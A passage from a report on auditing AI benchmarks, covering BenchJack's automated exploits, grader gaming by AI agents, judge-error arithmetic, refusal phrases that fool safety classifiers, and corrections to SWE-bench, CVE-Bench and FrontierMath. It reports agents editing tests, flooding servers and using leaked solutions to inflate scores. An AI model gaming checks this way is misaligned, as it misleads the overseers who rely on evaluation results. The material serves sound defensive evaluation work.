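Finally, BenchJack writes a program that gets the highest score it can without doing any of the tasks. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and can use only the information and actions that a model would have during a real test. Anyone can check the findings by running the program and looking at the score, whereas an expert would have to assess a list of suspected flaws one by one.

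Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular agent benchmarks containing 8,614 tasks. It found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks. On the tenth, AgentBench, its program passed less than 90% of the tasks. Most of the flaws affect either a single task or the whole benchmark. One flaw that affects the whole benchmark is enough for a perfect score, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to game.

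All ten benchmarks test ability, mostly in programming and computer use. Poor isolation and misplaced trust in the agent's output would be just as serious in a test of whether agents can carry out cyberattacks. The results are less informative about refusal benchmarks, which often use a judge model. Only one of the ten, WebArena, is listed as using one, so the count of zero for judge manipulation doesn't show that refusal benchmarks are safe from it.

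### What models actually exploit

BenchJack can read all of the benchmark's code, and its only goal is a high score. A model under test usually has less access and often does the task honestly. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) audited 1,968 tasks and found that leading models could game 16% of them. The attackers in that audit started from the task description alone, according to *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*.

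The rate in ordinary testing can be even lower. Hamin and Edelman, reporting on CAISI's search of its past transcripts, separated grader gaming from solutions that models looked up. Gaming succeeded in at least 0.2% of logs for SWE-bench Verified and at least 4.8% for CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of cyberattack ability. Failed attempts were more common. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, several models edited the tests that would check their work, but CAISI notes that the harness restores those files before scoring.

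Newer agents may be more likely to take shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges found that seven leading agents had gamed the scoring in 57.1% of runs. Instructions that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. The warning Kouremetis and colleagues gave on Cybench worked much better, perhaps because it was more explicit.

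A reviewer checking whether a published score is inflated needs a record of what happened during each run. A scan before the test can't show which runs involved gaming, and the final answer may not either. In *BenchShield* (2026), 314 of 456 recorded runs contained gaming, and the agents had usually done some honest work first.

Benchmark owners can publish their own search of those records. In the audit of *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, language models read every run and people checked each case that counted. A case counts if the agent's commands show that it was trying to game the score, even if it later undid the attempt. The agent's stated reasoning can support a case but isn't required, because the amount visible varies widely between models. The released data lists 11 borderline cases that the audit didn't count, so outsiders who prefer a stricter rule can add them.

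### What a repair proves

BenchJack can also work in a loop with a second coding agent. BenchJack attacks the benchmark, the other agent repairs it, and BenchJack attacks the repaired version.

After one round of repairs, the original exploits failed almost everywhere. But when BenchJack searched again, it often found new ones, and only four of the repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues blame the original designs. For example, if the agent and the scorer run in the same program, a small patch can't separate them, and the owners have to rebuild that part of the benchmark.

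They continued the loop on the four benchmarks where it had worked best: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Within three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The other six benchmarks would probably not improve as much, since these four were chosen for their sounder designs.

A rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so both could miss the kinds of flaws that Claude tends to overlook. Two human review teams with the same background could also miss the same flaws.

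Testing a tool on the faults its developers used to improve it gives even weaker evidence. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences* describes a different automated system that audited 13 benchmarks and detected all 50 problems in a catalogue of known ones. Its developers had kept improving the detectors until they found all 50, so the result does not show how many unfamiliar problems the system would miss.

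A repair is more convincing if it stops an attacker that played no part in making it. The hacker-fixer study tested its repairs against exploits that other people had documented and against new attacks by stronger models. On the first level of KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics chips, the repairs stopped every attack of both kinds. On Terminal-Bench, they lowered the success rate only from 50% to 39% for the documented exploits and from 39% to 17% for new attacks without hints.

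Reviewers also have to check that honest solutions still pass, because a scorer that rejected every submission would block every exploit too. In the same study, a separate model tested this by trying to solve the tasks properly. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) guards against mistaking an honest solution for an exploit, since "repairing" it would damage the benchmark. When the attacker reaches the target score, a judge decides whether it found an exploit or solved the task.

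Owners should also read transcripts of new attempts after a repair. In three case studies, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that replaying the old attempts was not enough. Its method is to collect new attempts on the repaired benchmark and judge them by the same standard as the old ones.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues developed a manual alternative, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Reviewers use the first part to check whether an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability being tested. They use the second to check whether the scorer records a success only when the agent has completed the task. The third part covers how the benchmark's owners report the results.

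The checklist questions include whether the harness clears leftover data between tasks, whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer, and whether the owners have evidence that a judge model agrees with people. Reviewers give a benchmark one point for each item it satisfies. Zhu and colleagues then ran an experiment for each problem they found with the checklist, to confirm it and measure its effect.

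"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" applies a checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their scoring, and all ten had weaknesses in their reporting of results. On SWE-Lancer, which tests paid programming work, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. KernelBench overstated agents' ability to write correct code by 31 percentage points.

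Zhu and colleagues reviewed WebArena manually and estimated that loose text matching and similar faults raised agents' scores by 5.2%. BenchJack passed nearly all the WebArena tasks without attempting them. The manual estimate is a better guide to how wrong past scores were, while BenchJack's result better shows how far a model could raise its score by exploiting the benchmark.

BenchJack searches only for ways to raise a score, while the checklist also covers other faults. WebArena's websites, for instance, limited how often agents could visit them, which stopped some agents from finishing tasks they might have been able to do. Using the checklist is laborious because someone has to go through its questions again for every new benchmark and major revision. An owner with limited time could run BenchJack first and have people review only the tasks that honest agents can't pass.

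### CVE-Bench after release

CVE-Bench tests whether AI agents can exploit real security flaws in web applications, so it is closer to a safety benchmark than most of the others in these audits. Its developers, some of whom helped write the checklist, used it to revise the benchmark after release. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang explain two main repairs in *CVE-Bench v2.0*.

The first came from a trial run in which a fairly weak agent based on GPT-4o kept passing a difficult task that required it to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The agent was contacting the server itself, and the scorer checked only that the server had been contacted, not where the request came from. The developers changed the server to accept traffic only from the application. The change affected three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%.

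The second repair changed how attacks on databases are scored. The scorer had searched a log for a sign of the attack, but that sign could appear even if the attack never ran. Agents now have to extract particular data from the database. This change affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%. The 2025 paper on the checklist reports a reduction of 33% in absolute terms, which is probably the same result rounded. These figures describe the largest fall, so they don't show how much the typical agent's score changed.

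Version 2.0 also fixed two tasks in which a failed login counted as a success, and one in which an agent could open the administrator's page without a password. When a test starts, the benchmark now generates the secrets that agents have to find, instead of storing them in its files, where a future model might learn them in training.

CAISI's search of its own transcripts supports these repairs. Its internal version of CVE-Bench contains some of the public tasks and some private ones. In several tasks, models had taken the target server offline with a generic flood of data instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. Different models had found loopholes in the same tasks, which suggests the tasks were at fault. CAISI said it would adopt the version 2.0 changes.

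The old scoring erred on the side of caution, but an overly strict replacement could make a dangerous agent look harmless by rejecting a real attack that took an unexpected route. A reviewer can test for this by running several versions of a known working attack on each repaired task.

Some of the shortcuts are dangerous in themselves. An agent that floods a server can knock it offline without showing that it can exploit a particular security flaw. Owners should score such a run as a failure on the intended task and report the behaviour separately, because it may matter to someone deciding whether to release the model.

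### How a judge's errors change the score

Most refusal benchmarks need a judge model to decide whether each reply is safe, and the judge's errors affect the result. Its false-safe rate is the share of unsafe replies it marks as safe, and its false-unsafe rate is the share of safe replies it marks as unsafe.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies, of which 100 are unsafe, and the judge has a false-safe rate of 30% and a false-unsafe rate of 10%. The judge correctly flags 70 of the unsafe replies and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 safe ones. The benchmark reports an unsafe rate of 16%, although the true rate is 10%, and 90 of the 160 flagged replies are safe.

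A second chatbot gives 400 unsafe replies out of 1,000. The judge catches 280 of them and wrongly flags 60 of the 600 safe ones, so its reported unsafe rate is 34%. The judge's errors raise the safer chatbot's reported rate and lower the second chatbot's. As a result, the second chatbot's reported rate is only about twice as high, although it is four times as likely to give an unsafe reply.

With p for the true unsafe rate, m for the false-safe rate and f for the false-unsafe rate, the calculation is

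reported rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The two errors cancel out when the true unsafe rate p equals f / (m + f), which is 25% here. With this judge, the measured unsafe rate is too high for models whose true rate is below 25% and too low for models whose true rate is above it.

If the error rates are known, a reviewer can reverse the calculation:

p = (reported rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

For the first chatbot this gives (0.16 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 0.10, the true rate. But small mistakes in the error rates matter. If the reviewer believed f was 12% instead of 10%, the estimate would be about 7%. Error rates measured on other replies, such as those MLCommons published for its jailbreak judge, may be useless.

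It is safer to check the judge on the benchmark's own replies. For the first chatbot, the judge flagged 160 replies and passed 840. Suppose the reviewer draws 200 replies at random from each group in a larger run with the same proportions, and people find 88 unsafe replies among the flagged ones and seven among the passed ones. The estimated unsafe rate is

0.16 × 88/200 + 0.84 × 7/200 ≈ 0.10

with a 95% interval from about 8% to 12%. This takes 400 human labels and doesn't rely on anyone else's error rates. The people doing the labelling shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, and at least two should label each reply independently so that the reviewer can measure how often people disagree.

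### Seven judges on C-SafeQA

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Who Judges the Judges?*) tested seven safety judges on C-SafeQA, a set of risky requests in Chinese. They disguised 538 plain requests in 21 ways, such as role-play, encoding and translation, to produce another 8,877. Four models answered all 9,415 requests, giving 37,660 replies.

Three leading AI models first judged each reply, and a fourth reviewed any disagreement. Three human experts then checked a sample without seeing each other's labels: 20% of the replies on which the first three models agreed, 40% of those on which they split two to one, and 80% of those on which all three differed. This uses the experts' time efficiently, but if the first three models all made the same mistake on a reply, there was only a one-in-five chance that an expert would check it.

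The table shows each judge's errors on replies to the disguised requests. The last column gives the result of the formula above for an imaginary model with a true unsafe rate of 20%, about the average for the four real models on these requests.

| Judge | Unsafe replies marked safe | Safe replies marked unsafe | Unsafe rate it would report if the true rate were 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% | 3% | 7% |
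| NeMo Guard | 74% | 6% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as safe | 55% | 7% | 15% |
| MD-Judge | 53% | 8% | 16% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 36% | 12% | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as unsafe | 40% | 15% | 24% |
| PolyGuard | 57% | 69% | 64% |

The same model could therefore appear to give unsafe replies 7% of the time or 64%, depending on the judge. Even the judges whose rates are closest to 20% often misjudge individual replies. YuFeng-XGuard misses more than a third of the unsafe replies, but it wrongly flags enough safe ones to bring its total close to 20%.

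The errors also depend on the type of request. The four models gave unsafe replies most often when the request involved hiding a message in the first characters of successive lines. In one version, an average of 91% of replies were unsafe, but the judges caught only 1% to 26% of the unsafe ones. On three kinds of role-play, PolyGuard flagged at least 98% of the safe replies, so its success in catching unsafe replies there is little evidence that it can tell the two apart.

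Some of the apparent errors may be policy differences. In one example, a model accurately translated a French sentence calling smoking one of life's pleasures and dismissing talk of its dangers. The reference label is "unsafe" because the reply repeats the claim without a warning. YuFeng-XGuard marked it as safe, and many people would agree. The full policy behind the labels is private, so outsiders can't tell how many of the apparent errors are like this one. The results also cover only single-turn requests in Chinese, and the judges may do better or worse in other settings.

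Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses a judge should report how many unsafe replies it catches, how many safe ones it flags, and how often its flags are right. They also recommend breaking down its disagreements with the reference labels by topic and type of attack, and stating how "disputed" verdicts and output that can't be converted into a verdict are handled. NeMo Guard produced 625 outputs that couldn't be converted, which the table leaves out. If the replies it was judging in those cases were unusually hard, its real performance was worse than its scores in the table.

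### Refusal phrases that mislead judges

The scorer in the invented benchmark counts any reply containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal. Trained judges can make a milder form of the same mistake. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added only a refusal phrase to harmful replies. They tested nine versions of safety classifiers from six families, including WildGuard, which enforced OLMo's safety rules in the DEF CON contest.

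On one English test set, WildGuard labelled only 67% of the harmful replies as harmful. For 38% of all the harmful replies, more than half of those it had caught, at least one of three refusal phrases changed the verdict to harmless when added to the start of the reply. Adding an unrelated or neutral sentence changed the verdict in under 1% of cases, so extra text alone does not explain the effect.

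The likely cause is the training data. Of the 21,286 replies to harmful prompts in WildGuard's training set, 10,651 contain refusals, all labelled harmless. A classifier trained on this data is unlikely to learn that a reply can refuse in one sentence and help in the next. Two classifiers trained on a set with more varied safe replies were fooled only about 5% of the time, close to their rates for the neutral sentences. Smaller versions of a classifier were generally easier to fool than larger ones.

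On a refusal benchmark, this error makes models look safer. A developer who trains a model against such a judge could also unintentionally teach it to apologise before giving harmful advice. Reviewers can repeat the experiment on any judge they can run, using a few hundred replies that people have labelled harmful, a refusal phrase, and a neutral sentence of similar length as a control. The study covered specialised classifiers, so the test is also worth running on the large general-purpose models that some benchmarks use as judges.

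Feng and colleagues also partly repaired the error by switching off a small share of each classifier's internal components that contributed to it. Across seven classifiers, the average rate at which an opening refusal phrase made them miss harmful content fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The repair also worked on another test set and when the phrase came later in the reply. However, the main tests used the same three phrases as the repair, so a classifier's owners should test new phrases before relying on the repair.

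## Correcting, rescoring or withdrawing a benchmark

Once judges confirm a fault, the benchmark's owners have to decide how to fix it and what to do about published scores. HAWK's designers could withdraw their signature scheme within a day because nobody depended on it yet. But by the time reviewers find a fault in a popular safety benchmark, developers may have quoted its scores to justify releasing several models.

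### Six possible responses

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback | What happens to published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the item | The prompt is sound but its label is wrong | A public correction can reach later models | The owners rescore saved replies |
| Drop the item | Experts can't agree on an answer, or the item repeats another | The benchmark covers less | The owners recalculate without it |
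| Replace the item | The benchmark needs an item of that kind | The new item may be easier or harder | The owners run the models on the new item |
| Issue a new version | Many items have changed, or the harness or scorer has | Old and new scores aren't comparable | They stay up under the old version number |
| Add a warning | The owners know of a serious fault but are still checking it | Readers can't tell how wrong each score is | They stay up with the warning attached |
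| Withdraw the benchmark | No repair would make the scores support the claim | Users lose a comparison with older models | They stay on record, marked as unreliable |

Removing faulty prompts is quick, but it can undermine a specific claim without changing the overall score much. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 prompts includes 12 about biological weapons, nine of them faulty. Removing those nine changes the overall score by less than a point, but leaves only three prompts to support any claim about biological weapons. The owners should write replacements or stop making that claim.

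Owners also have to decide how often to change the benchmark. After auditing Terminal-Bench 2, jonathanpgabor argued for small, frequent versions. He wanted a version 2.1 within days that repaired only the faulty tasks, so that models would have to be rerun only on those. A professional benchmark maintainer replied that this underestimated the work, because agent benchmarks take a long time to run and developers stop offering old models. The maintainer added that a benchmark should stay fixed so that people can compare results over time.

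A reasonable compromise is for a benchmark's owners to publish each confirmed fault promptly but change the benchmark only on set dates, perhaps twice a year. If a fault makes unsafe models look safe, the owners should add a warning immediately. They can also decide in advance what would make them withdraw the benchmark, such as a fault rate above 10% in a random sample, because a limit is easier to agree on before anyone knows whose scores it will affect.

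### Rescoring 500 items

Suppose a model scores 275 out of 500, or 55%, and reviewers then show that the answer key is wrong on 50 items. The model matched five of those wrong answers, so it answered 270 of the other 450 items correctly. If the owners drop the 50 faulty items, its score becomes

270 / 450 = 60%

If they correct the key instead, the score depends on how many of the 50 the model really got right. With 30 right, it is

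(270 + 30) / 500 = 60%

The two methods agree here only because 30 out of 50 is also 60%. If each item has one right answer, the model was wrong on the five where it matched the faulty key, so it could have got anywhere from 0 to 45 of the 50 right, for a corrected score of 54% to 63%. Benchmark writers probably make more mistakes on hard questions. If so, dropping the faulty items makes the benchmark easier and raises most models' scores.

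A second model scores 280 on the original benchmark, one point ahead of the first. It matches 25 of the 50 wrong answers in the answer key, perhaps because it was trained on the key, and answers 20 of those 50 questions correctly.

| | Original key | Faulty items dropped | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 275/500 = 55% | 270/450 = 60% | 300/500 = 60% |
| Second model | 280/500 = 56% | 255/450 ≈ 57% | 275/500 = 55% |

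Either correction puts the first model ahead, so the owners can't repair old scores by adding five points to all of them.

Comparing scores from different versions can also mislead readers. If a developer tests a third model only on the corrected benchmark and reports 58%, that model appears to beat the first model's published 55%, although the first model would get 60% on the corrected version. The owners should therefore run both versions on the same models, with the same harness and settings, and publish both sets of scores together.

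If only the answer key has changed, the benchmark's owners can rescore saved replies without running the models again. If the wording of items has changed, the models have to answer those items again, and some models may no longer be available. For those models, the owners can still publish scores on the 450 unchanged items, which gives readers a fair comparison with newer models.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

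The best-documented revisions are all to benchmarks that measure ability. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and kept 500 to create SWE-bench Verified. Coding scores also matter for safety, because OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second review. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, but the tests failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for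 features that the description didn't include. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests also checked the repair of two others.

The 59.4% comes to 82 of the 138 audited problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The higher figure should not be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. That selection favors problems with overly strict tests and tends to leave out problems whose tests accept wrong solutions, so the audit provides little evidence about faults that raise scores.

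If no honest solution could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress.

OpenAI also found signs that models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem, over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of the original fix or problem description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID.

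This is good evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how many points the models gained. GPT-5.2's 31 successes, some of which may have been good guesses, amount to 6.2 points. Strict tests lower scores and leaked solutions raise them, so a total could look plausible even if both errors were large.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. That seems right, since repairing the 82 faulty problems would not have removed the solutions from models' training data. But OpenAI published no corrected scores with the announcement, so readers still couldn't tell which past comparisons to trust.

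### The replacement fails too

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February, when it checked Pro for leaked solutions and found fewer, but retracted the recommendation in July. Pro was likely to have the same faults because it also takes its tasks from the history of real software projects, where programmers write tests to check one particular change.

In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks, identified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI put the overall share of broken tasks at about 30%.

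This audit covered tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents found it in only 4.1%.

The best published score on the public tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Loose tests were the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so it passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault. It may have guessed the unstated requirements, remembered the original solution from training, or looked it up, which Cursor's audit found models doing on this benchmark. Some broken tasks therefore make scores too low and others make them too high, and nobody can correct the 80.3% without examining the individual runs.

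OpenAI did not put the other 445 tasks through either detailed review. If 5% of them were also broken, that would add about 22 tasks, or three percentage points. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks would have shown roughly how many broken tasks the filter had missed.

### FrontierMath's corrected version

On 11 May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI added a warning to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the results page for FrontierMath, its set of very difficult maths problems. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. It promised corrected scores after human review.

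Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June and kept the old one available. According to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that the model rankings stayed similar but all models scored higher on the new version.

When Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate. From this it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time. The later audit found more than four times as many errors as the cautious estimate allowed, so some of those problems may have looked too hard only because the stored answer was wrong.

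| Benchmark | Faulty items | Who audited it | The auditor's interest | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | At least 82 of 500 | OpenAI | Created it, and its models compete on it | Anyone, since the problems are public |
| SWE-bench Pro | 200 to 249 of 731 | OpenAI | Had recommended it, and its models compete on it | Anyone, since these tasks are public |
| FrontierMath | 147 of 350 | Epoch AI | Created it with OpenAI's funding | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for much of the set |

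OpenAI has a commercial interest in which coding benchmarks people trust. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a developer whose progress seems to have stalled has a reason to blame the test. But OpenAI was criticising its own earlier work and reported leaks in its own model. Readers can also easily confirm the specific faults. For example, the problem about type hints never mentions `get_annotation`.

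Outsiders can't check the corrections to most of FrontierMath, because only 12 of its 338 remaining problems are public. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. OpenAI can see the solutions to all but 50 of them, and Epoch can't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the corrected version at its release, therefore couldn't check whether the corrections were fair to its model.

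There is no evidence that the corrections favoured OpenAI, and the similar rankings suggest that they did not. Still, Epoch could reassure rival developers by letting an independent mathematician check a random sample of the corrections, if OpenAI agreed. If the mathematician checked 30 of the 135 corrected problems and found them all sound, the share of bad corrections would probably be below 10%.

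### Safety benchmarks after an outside attack

Few safety benchmarks have a public record of formal correction after an outside attack, and there seems to be no clear case of formal withdrawal. CVE-Bench, the test of cyberattack ability, has a corrected version, but its developers issued it mostly in response to faults they had found themselves.

TruthfulQA was introduced in 2021 to test whether language models repeat common misconceptions. In one format, the model chooses the true answer from several options. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree, which applies a short series of yes-or-no rules, could in theory score 79.6% in this format without seeing the questions, because the pattern of the answer options revealed too much about which one was true.

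After seeing a draft of the criticism, TruthfulQA's creators wrote a version with only two options per question, which stops a model from picking the odd one out. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that models scored very similarly on both versions. The creators concluded that models weren't exploiting the fault much and that past results were probably valid. They still recommended the new version because future models might learn to exploit the old one.

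This was a good response to an outside attack, but the comparison can't rule out shortcuts that both versions share. *Judging by the Cover* describes a simple statistical model that separates true from false answers in the two-option version without seeing the questions, using six features of the text, including an answer's length, how much hedging it contains and whether it opens with a negation. If language models also use these cues, their scores on the two versions could be similar and still too high.

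CrowS-Pairs, a 2020 benchmark of 1,508 examples that tests for social stereotypes, carries a warning but has not been corrected. Its download page still offers the data, with a notice that outside researchers, Blodgett and colleagues (2021), found problems serious enough that the benchmark may not be a good indicator of bias. The notice will probably reach people who download the data there, but not people who read an old CrowS-Pairs score in a paper.

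The record may be short partly because benchmark owners don't want the continuing work. Sanmi Koyejo, who worked on the Stanford audit of nine benchmarks, told Stanford HAI that most people reacted to the audit by agreeing that measurements should be more reliable, but that many were reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

### Recording findings in BenchRisk

A fault in one benchmark often exists in others, so it helps to record it where owners of other benchmarks will look. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchRisk, a public list of ways a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it. The list began with problems MLCommons found in an early version of its own safety benchmark. After studying 26 benchmarks, the team had 57 such failure modes and 196 measures that reduce them.

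BenchRisk gives each failure mode a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1, the worst case. Then

risk = severity × likelihood

and a benchmark earns points for the risk that its owners remove. If developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, for example, they can keep adjusting a model until its score rises. This has a severity of 0.8, so the initial risk is also 0.8. MLCommons doesn't offer AILuminate's official test on demand, which BenchRisk estimates cuts the likelihood by 70%. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and AILuminate earns 0.56 points. If two measures each halve the likelihood, they leave a quarter of it.

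BenchRisk adds up these points separately for five qualities: whether a benchmark covers what it claims to, gives correct results, gives consistent results, stays useful over time and makes sense to its users. It converts each total to a scale on which 100 means the owners have removed all known risk.

Anyone can propose a new failure mode or measure for BenchRisk through a GitHub form, and its maintainers decide whether to accept it. One candidate came from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Its creators suspected that competitors had tuned their systems to the private test set over about 10,000 evaluations in four years. The existing entry covered only unlimited evaluations, so the BenchRisk team drafted a new one.

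Findings from an outside review could enter in the same way. Suppose reviewers report the "I'm sorry" fault in the invented refusal benchmark's scorer, and the maintainers add this kind of error with a severity of 0.8. The benchmark's owners respond that people check a sample of each model's replies by hand. The maintainers estimate that these checks halve the likelihood of the error, so the benchmark earns 0.4 points. The benchmark loses those points if a later reviewer proves that nobody did the checks.

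Adding entries to BenchRisk's list of failure modes also changes the scores of benchmarks that have stayed the same. A benchmark that has removed 4 of 8 points of known risk scores 50 out of 100. If a failure mode with a severity of 0.8 is added and the benchmark's owners do nothing about it, the score falls to about 45 (4 / 8.8). BenchRisk scores therefore need version numbers as much as benchmark scores do.

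BenchRisk assesses how people build and run a benchmark rather than counting its wrong items, so a single wrong label wouldn't affect the score. The scores also depend on judgement. When five team members separately assessed one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of failure modes may favour the benchmarks they studied first, both from MLCommons. AILuminate has the highest average score, and at least one of BenchRisk's creators also worked on it.

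The team expects benchmark owners to score their own work in future, because they know details that outsiders can't see. BenchRisk won't require evidence. The owners of the invented benchmark could then earn 0.4 points just by saying that they check replies by hand, and would keep those points unless an outsider could show that they don't.
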